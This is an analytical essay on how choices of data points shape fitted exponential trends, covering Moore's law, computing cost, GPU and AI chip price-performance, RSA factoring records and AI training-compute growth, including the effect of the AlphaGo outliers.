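Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that the acceleration is ending, not as a forecast of infinite progress. He gives world population as a precedent. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth fell below that curve in the early 1970s, more than 50 years before the predicted date. A hyperbola can therefore fit many centuries of data and then stop fitting well before its singularity.

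Korotayev's date of 2029 and Kurzweil's date of 2045 come from different data. Kurzweil says his milestone charts are not for extrapolation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument for 2045, which starts from the falling cost of computing. Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation would require a factor of a billion, since on Kurzweil's figures annual production would match all living human brains in the early 2030s. His date depends on that threshold and on the trend in computing cost, so correcting the milestone list would not change it.

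## Records of chips, computers and computing cost

Unlike a milestone, the cost of computing can be measured in units. Other people can check a chip's component count, speed and price, and some hardware series cover most of a century. The analyst still has to decide which machines to include, how to measure speed and whose prices to use.

### Moore's five points

Gordon Moore was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Electronics, 1965). The magazine had asked him to forecast the next ten years of the industry, and he wanted to show that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics, so he looked at the manufacturing cost per component. Adding components to a chip lowers this cost at first, but beyond a certain number so many chips come out defective that it rises again. In 1965 the cost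 per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore found that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

*Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) counts only five points in Moore's data, and *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) traces all of them to one company, Fairchild. The earliest was Fairchild's first planar transistor, from 1959, which counts as one component. The latest was a device with about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet released. The points between them were chips from Fairchild's Micrologic family.

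The two end points largely determine the slope. A line through those two points alone gives a doubling time of 12.2 months and a forecast of about 55,000 components in 1975. If the laboratory device had contained 30 components instead of 60, the doubling time would have been 14.7 months and the forecast about 8,700.

The forecast nevertheless turned out well. Moore recalls that he never expected it to be precise, but that the points he added over the next ten years fell close to the line. Inside knowledge was part of his advantage. In an interview for *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), he estimated that he knew about new products a year or two before most people did.

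### The 1975 revision

By 1975, 16 years of yearly doubling had multiplied the number of components per chip by about 65,000. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split this growth into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor, and finer lines had made components 32 times denser. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly better use of space that earlier designs had devoted to wiring and to isolating components from each other.

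Gordon Moore expected chip area and line width to keep improving at the same pace, but he saw little room left for gains from clever design. His newest data point was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory chip whose parts were already packed about as closely as possible. He thought better packing could add at most another factor of four.

Of the 16 doublings, 4.3 came from area, 5 from finer lines and 6.7 from cleverness. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore later wrote that, for simplicity, he had rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of the doublings, which leaves one every two years.

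In 1975 the data still followed the yearly line, so he could not have reached this figure by choosing different points. He instead predicted the change of slope from its cause.

In 1975, Moore correctly predicted the new rate of growth but not when it would begin. He expected yearly doubling to last about five more years because Intel had a 32-kilobit CCD memory almost ready for production, with 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit versions on the way. Relying on unreleased devices had helped him in 1965, but these memories failed because radiation from their own packaging could wipe out stored bits, and Intel never released a second CCD memory. Growth slowed immediately to doubling every two years. A forecast that assumed yearly doubling until 1980 would have been almost six times too high by then, because five years at that rate adds 2.5 more doublings than five years at the slower one.

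### Chips missing from the chart

Moore's 1975 chart shows four chips from the early 1960s and a large cluster from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. Moore's explanation, which Mollick found in a 1979 paper, is that products close to the potential limit of complexity were hard to find in those years. Moore wanted to show what manufacturers could produce economically, so he left out chips that used less than the available capacity. Mollick writes that the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

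Adding the missing chips probably wouldn't have made the line flatter. Most of the points are from the early 1970s, so the missing chips come before the average date, and low values there make a line slightly steeper. But the chart would have shown products falling behind in the late 1960s and then catching up, instead of one steady climb.

Moore had labelled the chart as showing "complex integrated circuits". In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted it in Science under the title "circuit complexity versus time of introduction". The new title left out Moore's restriction to complex circuits, so the chart appeared to show chips in general rather than selected leading chips. Mollick thinks that Noyce's articles did much to create the popular belief in an exact law.

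The kind of chip changed too. By the early 1980s people applied the law mainly to memory chips, and later to microprocessors as well. Mollick fitted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, a measure that leaves out growth in chip area. For microprocessors he plotted speed. Two processors lay well below the others because they were improved versions of older designs for cheap computers, and removing them made the fit much better. Leaving them out is reasonable if the trend is meant to describe leading processors, but not if it is meant to describe the processors available to buyers.

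The best-known version of the law is that performance doubles every 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) traces this figure to a calculation by Dave House, an Intel executive, and reports that Moore denied ever saying it. House was estimating chip performance, which depends on both the number of transistors and their speed. If the number doubles every 24 months and speed adds another 12% a year, performance doubles every 18 months.

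The doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months describe different periods and different quantities, though people often treat them as competing estimates of one rate. Over ten years, growth at these rates multiplies the starting level by about 1,000, 100 and 32.

### The cost of computing over many decades

Long series of computing cost have to put very different machines on one scale. Kurzweil's series in *The Singularity Is Near* runs from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 to modern chips. It curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time of computing per dollar falls from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at the end of the century.

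Other researchers found slower rates, which Epoch AI collected for a study of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). The economist William Nordhaus (2001) found a doubling time of 1.6 years. AI Impacts (2019) found a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years since 1940, or a doubling every 2.3 years. A billionfold improvement would take 30 years at a one-year doubling time, 48 years at Nordhaus's rate and 69 years at the AI Impacts rate.

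Much of the gap between the Nordhaus and AI Impacts estimates may come from their different units. Nordhaus counted instructions per second, while AI Impacts counted floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) used both units and got a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions, close to Nordhaus's, and 2.3 years for floating-point operations, the same as AI Impacts's.

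These series are good evidence that computing became exponentially cheaper for decades, through several complete changes of technology. No plausible choice of machines would remove a trend that large. The series are also long enough to be useful for testing forecasting methods on later data. They are much weaker evidence for the exact rate, or for whether the rate has recently changed, because estimates of both depend on what the analyst counts.

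### All GPUs, machine-learning GPUs and leaders

Epoch AI's study covers 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch merged two earlier collections and removed duplicates. It dropped GPUs from before 2006, partly because it could not verify their speeds and partly because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. It then fitted a line to speed per dollar for all the GPUs and for each of two smaller groups.

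| GPUs in the fit | Number | Doubling time of speed per dollar | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

The leaders improved more slowly than GPUs in general. Over the 15 years, the fitted line for all GPUs rose by about one more doubling than the line for the leaders, so the best buy went from far better than a typical GPU to only somewhat better.

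The machine-learning group appears to improve fastest, but its interval is wide and includes the rate for all GPUs. Epoch AI also suggests that the group's trend partly reflects a change in what laboratories bought, because researchers used mid-range GPUs in the early years and some of the best ones later. Epoch AI concluded that about 2.5 years was the best estimate of the underlying rate.

Smaller samples had given much more varied results. A 2019 study by Asya Bergal for AI Impacts found doubling times of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years, depending on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI suspects that the 1.8-year figure is unreliable because it is based on only nine data points.

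### Precision, peak speed and price

A GPU has several speeds because it can work with numbers of different lengths. Sixteen-bit numbers are less precise than 32-bit or 64-bit numbers but faster to process, and AI training rarely needs the extra precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic. For 64-bit arithmetic, the doubling time was between 2.05 and 3.79 years, depending on the group of GPUs.

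The 64-bit figures also show how an inclusion rule can hide a decline. The researchers found that the 64-bit speed of each year's best GPU grew 41% a year, but they included only GPUs with more than eight 64-bit cores in each processing block. 64-bit speed peaked in 2022 and then fell as Nvidia gave more of the chip to AI arithmetic, and by 2025 its top GPU had too few 64-bit cores to qualify. The rule therefore removed the newest and weakest point from the end of the series, where it would have affected the estimated growth rate most.

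Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives a much faster rate. In 2024, Nvidia presented a version with a claimed thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version uses only five GPUs and mixes levels of precision. The series starts with 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and ends with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024, and the final figure also assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for about two of the ten doublings, and skipping zeros accounts for another. The remaining seven doublings in eight years give a doubling time of 1.1 years. Developers can use some of the extra speed from shorter numbers and skipped zeros in practice, but number lengths can't keep halving for long below four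 bits.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also found faster growth than Epoch AI's more recent hardware studies: 16-bit speed grew 62% a year rather than 36%, and 32-bit speed grew 51% rather than 28%. Epoch AI included about 170 devices from several makers and analysed tensor cores, which are special circuits for the matrix calculations in AI, separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two types into one series, switching to tensor cores once they became available, because both compete for space on the same chip. The combined series better describes what an AI developer gained, but part of its growth comes from the introduction of tensor cores, a design change that Nvidia can make only once.

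All of these figures use the maker's peak speed, which a GPU may not reach in real work. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor, doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A program that spends its time waiting for data would therefore have sped up much less than the peak figures suggest. Peak figures can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The agent estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which had improved.

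Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its top data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis for lack of a price. A launch price also reflects a chip's value for money only at release, and buyers may pay less later. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on the chip bought 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. A series of launch prices would leave out this gain.

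For this newer estimate, Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The data cover 24 types of AI chip over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. The data span three years and one change of chip generation, which is too little to establish a long-term rate.

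The trend also depends on which buyer's price is used. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only the cost of having them made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI uses the price that each chip's main owner pays, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. If these chips took a larger share of spending, average performance per dollar would rise even without technical progress.

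### AI chips and supercomputers in total

The computing power that companies install has grown faster than the power of each chip, because they also buy many more chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, during the rush to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

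Earlier estimates from Epoch AI used other start dates and other sets of chips. The total capacity of chips from all major designers grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. The capacity of Nvidia chips alone grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019, doubling every ten months. Both series measure all available capacity, not just new sales, so they can't directly replace the latest figure. But a series that starts in 2024 leaves out the surge of 2023, which a series that starts in 2022 fully includes.

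*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled data on 500 individual systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months, while their cost and power use doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion.

Those 500 systems were a small part of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 10 to 20% of global performance in March 2025, and has since stopped using it. If that share had stayed constant, it would not affect the measured growth rate, but if it had doubled over six years, the total performance of known systems would include one extra doubling. A measured doubling time of nine months would then correspond to a true doubling time of just over ten months.

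The database that replaced it relies on satellite images and permits. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For a series of records, total coverage matters less than whether the data include the largest site. Epoch AI lists nine records from August 2024 to May 2026, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips to 760,000, and gives a doubling time of seven months.

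The first two of these records are only three weeks apart, and because they come at the start of the series, they can strongly affect the slope of the fitted line. A refit without them, starting in February 2025, gives a doubling time of just over eight months. The line through all nine records, extended to January 2028, predicts a site equivalent to 5.2 million H100s. The largest site that Epoch AI expected by that date was equivalent to 3.7 million. Growth may be about to slow, or companies may not yet have announced the site that will set the record.

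### Factoring records

Three reasonable trend lines fitted to factoring records give different predictions for the same event. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large public number. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing such numbers as factoring challenges. The number in each name is a length, measured in decimal digits for RSA-100 and RSA-250 but in binary digits, or bits, for RSA-768 and RSA-896.

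Researchers factored RSA-100 (330 bits) in April 1991, RSA-768 in December 2009 and RSA-250 (829 bits) in February 2020. The next record came more than six years later. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (862 bits) on 3 September 2026. PostQuantum.com reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September. Each line below passes through two of the older records.

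| Line through records of | Bits per year | Prediction for September 2026 | Line reaches 896 bits in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 2009 | 23.4 | about 1,160 bits | mid-2015 |
| 1991 and 2020 | 17.3 | about 940 bits | early 2024 |
| 2009 and 2020 | 6.0 | about 870 bits | spring 2031 |

RSA-896 was factored 11 years later than the 1991–2009 trend line predicted and almost three years later than the 1991–2020 line predicted, but nearly five years earlier than the 2009–2020 line predicted. Sixteen days before that, the record was 862 bits, which was below all three lines.

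The slowest line also depends on which record it ends at. In December 2019, three months before RSA-250, the same team had factored RSA-240, which has 795 bits. A line from RSA-768 to RSA-240 rises by only 2.7 bits a year and reaches 813 bits in September 2026. Ending the line at RSA-250 instead more than doubles the slope.

Bits are not a linear measure of difficulty, because each additional bit multiplies the work instead of adding a fixed amount. Stamm-Wilbrandt, in *RSA_numbers*, timed the same software on one desktop processor. RSA-100 took 1 hour 33 minutes, and RSA-110, which is 34 bits longer, took 13 hours 44 minutes, almost nine times as long. For the number field sieve, the best method known for large numbers on ordinary computers, the work to factor a number N grows roughly as

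exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The number of bits is proportional to ln N, so a chart in bits resembles a logarithmic chart of the work. The resemblance is approximate because each added bit multiplies the work by a smaller factor when the number is larger. By this formula, the 61 bits from RSA-768 to RSA-250 multiplied the work by about six, but adding 61 bits to RSA-100 would multiply it by about 18.

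The work required for a record doubled about 24 times from 1991 to 2009, 2.6 times from 2009 to 2020 and 2.7 times from 2020 to 2026. The formula is only approximate, and the earliest records used another method, but none of the three results reverses on this scale. RSA-896 came about 13 years later than the 1991–2009 trend line predicts, between three and four years later than the 1991–2020 line predicts, and about four years earlier than the 2009–2020 line predicts.

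The disagreement comes from the ten years after 2009, when the record hardly rose. Setting a factoring record takes a great deal of computer time on a number with no other use, and RSA Laboratories had ended its challenge and withdrawn the prizes in 2007. The slow decade may therefore reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. In 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, AI coding agents adapted existing software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines, which made an attempt much easier to organise. The slow decade is weak evidence of how large a number people could have factored. Predicting the date of the next announced record, however, requires predicting how many people will try.

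## Training compute refitted with and without outliers

A training-compute trend can depend heavily on a couple of data points. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, each used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. Some published trends end with these programs, some have them near the middle and some leave them out. The doubling times in these trends range from 3.4 months to about a year.

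### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier wording that gave 3.5 months. OpenAI's chart showed 15 systems, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the chart, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

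The text accompanying OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives three conditions for including a result. The result had to be relatively well known, it had to use a lot of compute for its time, and there had to be enough information to estimate that compute. The second condition excluded some of the most important work of the period. OpenAI lists six such results separately, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training it took roughly 1/20,000 of the compute that AlphaGo Zero used four months later. But the chart does include DQN, a 2013 program for Atari games that used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute, so OpenAI did not apply the condition strictly.

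The first and last systems, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, almost entirely determine the estimated doubling time. Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000, or 18.2 doublings, in the just over five years between them, so a line through those two points alone gives a doubling time of 3.3 months.

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, but some required rougher guesses. For Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, OpenAI knew how long a research version had trained. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate for the research version by the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100), or about 32.

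In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network from the 1950s. Up to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The estimates for these older systems are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. But compute doubled about 26 times between 1959 and 2012, so errors of that size could not hide a change in doubling time from two years to a few months. The addendum is good evidence that growth sped up, but it provides little evidence about how fast the later growth was.

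### GPT-3 and the end of the fast trend

OpenAI had written that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the data and argued that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

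GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown by a factor of almost 600 in that time. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

AlphaGo Zero is near the end of OpenAI's series and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison. If DeepMind used an unusually large amount of compute to train it, OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate is too high and Lyzhov's is too low.

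### Three eras and a rule for outliers

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to include a learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. Each also had to meet at least one criterion for notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. Citations take years to build up, so for models from 2020 onwards the researchers relied on their own judgement instead.

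They then compared each model with others from about the same time:

Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models published within a year and a half or two years of it (the paper gives both windows). A Z of 1 means the model's log compute is one standard deviation above the mean for its contemporaries.

The researchers dropped models with a Z below −2. By their count this removed five of the 123, often from new areas such as poker or the card game Hanabi. They kept models with high compute because they wanted to study systems that push the limits. From 2016 on, they put models with a Z of 0.76 or more into a separate "large-scale" class.

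| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues call these periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. The exact date of the first boundary matters little, since starting the Deep Learning Era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

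The evidence for the third era is weaker. The researchers first decided by eye which models looked like outliers and then chose thresholds that would select them. In a normal distribution, 22% of values lie above a threshold of only 0.76 standard deviations over the mean, and in one of the paper's fits for 2016 to 2022 the large-scale class contains 19 of 79 models, or 24%. A single population with a wide spread would therefore produce a class of about this size, with an average well above the rest. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 lengthens the large-scale doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but this doesn't test whether there are two groups. The researchers write that they are not confident in the distinction between them.

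They based this on the fact that the training compute of regular-scale models kept growing at the same rate before and after 2016, while companies suddenly began to spend far more on a few projects. They also used it to explain OpenAI's result. For the period from AlexNet to December 2017, their larger data set gave a doubling time of 3.7 months for all 31 models and 4.5 months without the large-scale ones, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. The main problem with OpenAI's estimate was therefore that its period ended just after a burst of very large projects, rather than that its sample was small.

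Low outliers can also change a trend, flattening the line when they come late in the series. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, got a doubling time of 6.2 months without unusually efficient models and about seven months with them. Over ten doublings, that difference would move a forecast by about eight months.

### Record-setting models without the two Go programs

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to only the models that used more compute than any earlier model. They warn against relying on such fits because outliers are likely to dominate them. For 2016 to 2022, they report the trend with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

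| Record-setting models, 2016 to 2022 | Number | Growth per year, in powers of ten | 95% interval | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both programs | 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year with the programs included, but its table gives 8.5 months. By the table's figures, excluding the programs shortens the doubling time by only a month, but it narrows the uncertainty considerably. With the programs, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Without them, the interval for the slope corresponds to a doubling time of roughly 6 to 12 months.

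Removing two models raised the number of points from seven to nine, because four later models that had not exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute became records once it was removed. The two fits therefore differ by six points, with two removed and four added. The four new points fill the gap between 2017 and 2021, which helps explain why the second line fits so much better.

### The same two programs at the end and in the middle

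Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months from September 2015 to December 2017, and every 10.7 months when they extended the series to February 2022. The AlphaGo programs are near the end of the first series and in the first half of the second. But large-scale models released after AlphaGo Zero had a doubling time of 8.7 months on their own, so growth also slowed.

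Holding the other points fixed separates the two effects. The table below uses record-setting models from Epoch AI's list, counting records from AlexNet onwards and ignoring AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It then adds those two models at their 2022 estimates of 1.5 × 10²³ and 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively.

| Other records in the fit | Doubling time without the pair | Doubling time with the pair |
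|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to October 2017 | 3.5 months | 3.2 months |
| October 2015 to February 2022 | 7.3 months | 8.4 months |

In the first series, the two high values come about three years after the average date of the other points, so they make the line steeper. In the second, they come about a year before the average date of the other points, so they make the line flatter, as expected from the slope formula.

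The refit also shows that record training compute doubled every 3.5 months up to 2017 even without the AlphaGo programs. OpenAI's rate was a fair description of its period, but growth slowed afterwards, so the forecast would still have been too high if the two programs had been dropped.

The programs would not have looked like outliers in 2017 either. AlphaGo Zero was about five times above the line through the earlier records, or 1.2 standard errors of prediction, which is well inside a 95% prediction interval. Against the other records of 2015 to 2022, it was about 43 times above the line, or four standard errors. (These figures assume independent points, which records are not.) The measurement was the same in both cases, but AlphaGo Zero became an outlier because training compute grew more slowly in the models that came later.

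### Epoch AI's estimate of four to five times a year

Several researchers who wrote the 2022 paper later worked at Epoch AI, which revisited the question in 2024 with more than three times as many compute estimates. Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months, as the best summary of recent growth. To identify frontier models, it replaced the Z-score with a simpler rule, counting models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released.

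On the same 2024 data, the old Z-score rule gave training compute growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, while the new top-10 rule gave 5.3 times. Epoch AI preferred the top-10 rule partly because it is less sensitive to outliers.

Even so, the paper left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its main frontier trend. It called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they played games, relied on intensive reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. According to the paper, the two programs also distorted the trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

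Epoch AI published the fits both ways. The growth rates are for top-10 models up to May 2024, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Shape of the trend | With the AlphaGo programs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line since 2010 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Slope changes in January 2018: later rate | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Slope changes and the line may jump in mid-2018: later rate | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) |

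Excluding the two AlphaGo programs makes no visible difference to a single straight line, because they are near the middle of a 14-year series. The exclusion matters most when the trend is fitted as two segments that have to meet in January 2018. The AlphaGo programs came only months before that date and raise the meeting point, so the later segment starts too high and rises too slowly. If the segments don't have to meet, the later one can start lower, and most of the difference disappears.

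Epoch AI scored each shape on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The line with a jump scored best when the two AlphaGo programs were included, but the line with only a bend scored best, by a small margin, when they were removed. In both cases, a line with a break scored clearly better than a single straight line.

The gap between 3.3x and 4.2x growth per year matters for a forecast, because training compute would take 7.7 years to grow by a factor of 10,000 at the lower rate and 6.4 years at the higher one.

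Epoch AI also varied the number of top models from 5 to 20. Growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, and a trend with a break always fit better than a single straight line. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the cutoff, although the sets overlap heavily, since every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20. The test is less useful for judging the effect of the AlphaGo programs, because the growth rate is the slope of one straight line, which hardly changes whether they are included or excluded.

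Other choices of data points had larger effects. A fit to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone showed training compute growing 10.9 times a year (90% interval 4.0 to 62.6), while a fit to all of the company's top models showed 5.3 times a year. With data up to June 2020, the growth rate was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. With data up to May 2024, the rates were 4.1 and 5.3.

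### The latest figures and undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This series covers only language models that were among the five largest at release, so the choice to include or exclude AlphaGo does not affect it.

Epoch AI's headline growth rate for training compute is 4.4 times a year. The regression table behind that figure, which covers 428 models, gives 4.7 times a year for all notable models since 2010, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

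The definition of a notable model has changed since 2022. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model now needs 5,000 citations instead of 1,000 to qualify by citations, but it can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million. The cost rule selects models partly by training compute, the quantity being plotted. Hardly any training run cost that much in the early 2010s (AlexNet needed two graphics cards for less than a week), so the rule mostly adds high points late in the series, which would make the line steeper. The citation rule may make it less steep, because recent models have had less time to collect citations.

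The newest points are also the least certain, because leading developers often disclose too little for anyone to count operations or chip-hours. Epoch AI may then infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute to reference models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a new model probably needed to reach its score. The method assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the reference models, so for leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer has found better training methods than those behind the reference models, the estimate will be too high, and some progress in methods will look like growth in compute.

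Epoch AI inferred other estimates from partial hardware details or leaks. These may be too high or too low by as much as a factor of 30, which equals about two years of growth at five times a year. If the estimates for all recent models were off by this much in the same direction, the slope of the fitted trend would change.

Missing models can also change the slope of the trend line. Epoch AI's list for the notable-model trend ends in September 2025. It includes seven models released after xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of the seven, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 3% as much compute. If the biggest developers disclose too little to estimate their models' training compute, the later data points are mostly smaller models and growth appears to slow.

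In the frontier series, training compute for the largest known run grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4. If it had continued to grow from Grok 4 at five times a year, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. No known run is that large, so either growth has slowed or larger runs are undisclosed, and the published data can't show which.

### Was it right to leave the AlphaGo programs out?

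The best argument for leaving them out is that their compute totals include generating the training data. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games it played against itself. *Zero performance*, a post on the Computer-go mailing list, estimated that this self-play used more than 1,500 of Google's TPU chips. The machines that trained the network had 64 GPUs. A language model of the time learned from existing text, which took no compute to produce. Comparing the two totals therefore counts the work of producing data for AlphaGo Zero but not for the language model.

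Epoch AI's current figures seem to reflect this distinction. They are 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master, hundreds of times less than before, and Epoch AI gives no reason for the change. The AlphaGo Zero figure matches the compute used for the network's updates alone. DeepMind's 2017 paper describes a network with 80 main layers of 256 filters each, and one pass over a 19 × 19 board takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. An update takes three times as many per position. DeepMind trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, which gives 6.5 × 10²⁰.

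By this count, neither program set a record for training compute. AlphaGo Zero used about a tenth of the compute of GNMT, which Google had published a year earlier, so there is no longer an outlier to remove. Changing what counts as training compute has affected the fitted trend more than removing any data point has.

Leaving out the compute AlphaGo Zero used to generate games has become harder to defend. Developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning too, and much of that compute goes into generating attempts at problems for the model to learn from. An analyst who excludes the games should also exclude those attempts, or explain the difference.

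The data on game-playing systems also support treating AlphaGo separately. Sevilla and colleagues found similar trends for vision and language but none for games, where the 95% interval was too wide to show whether compute was rising. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. DeepMind was apparently willing to pay so much for a famous demonstration that its spending was a poor guide to ordinary model development.

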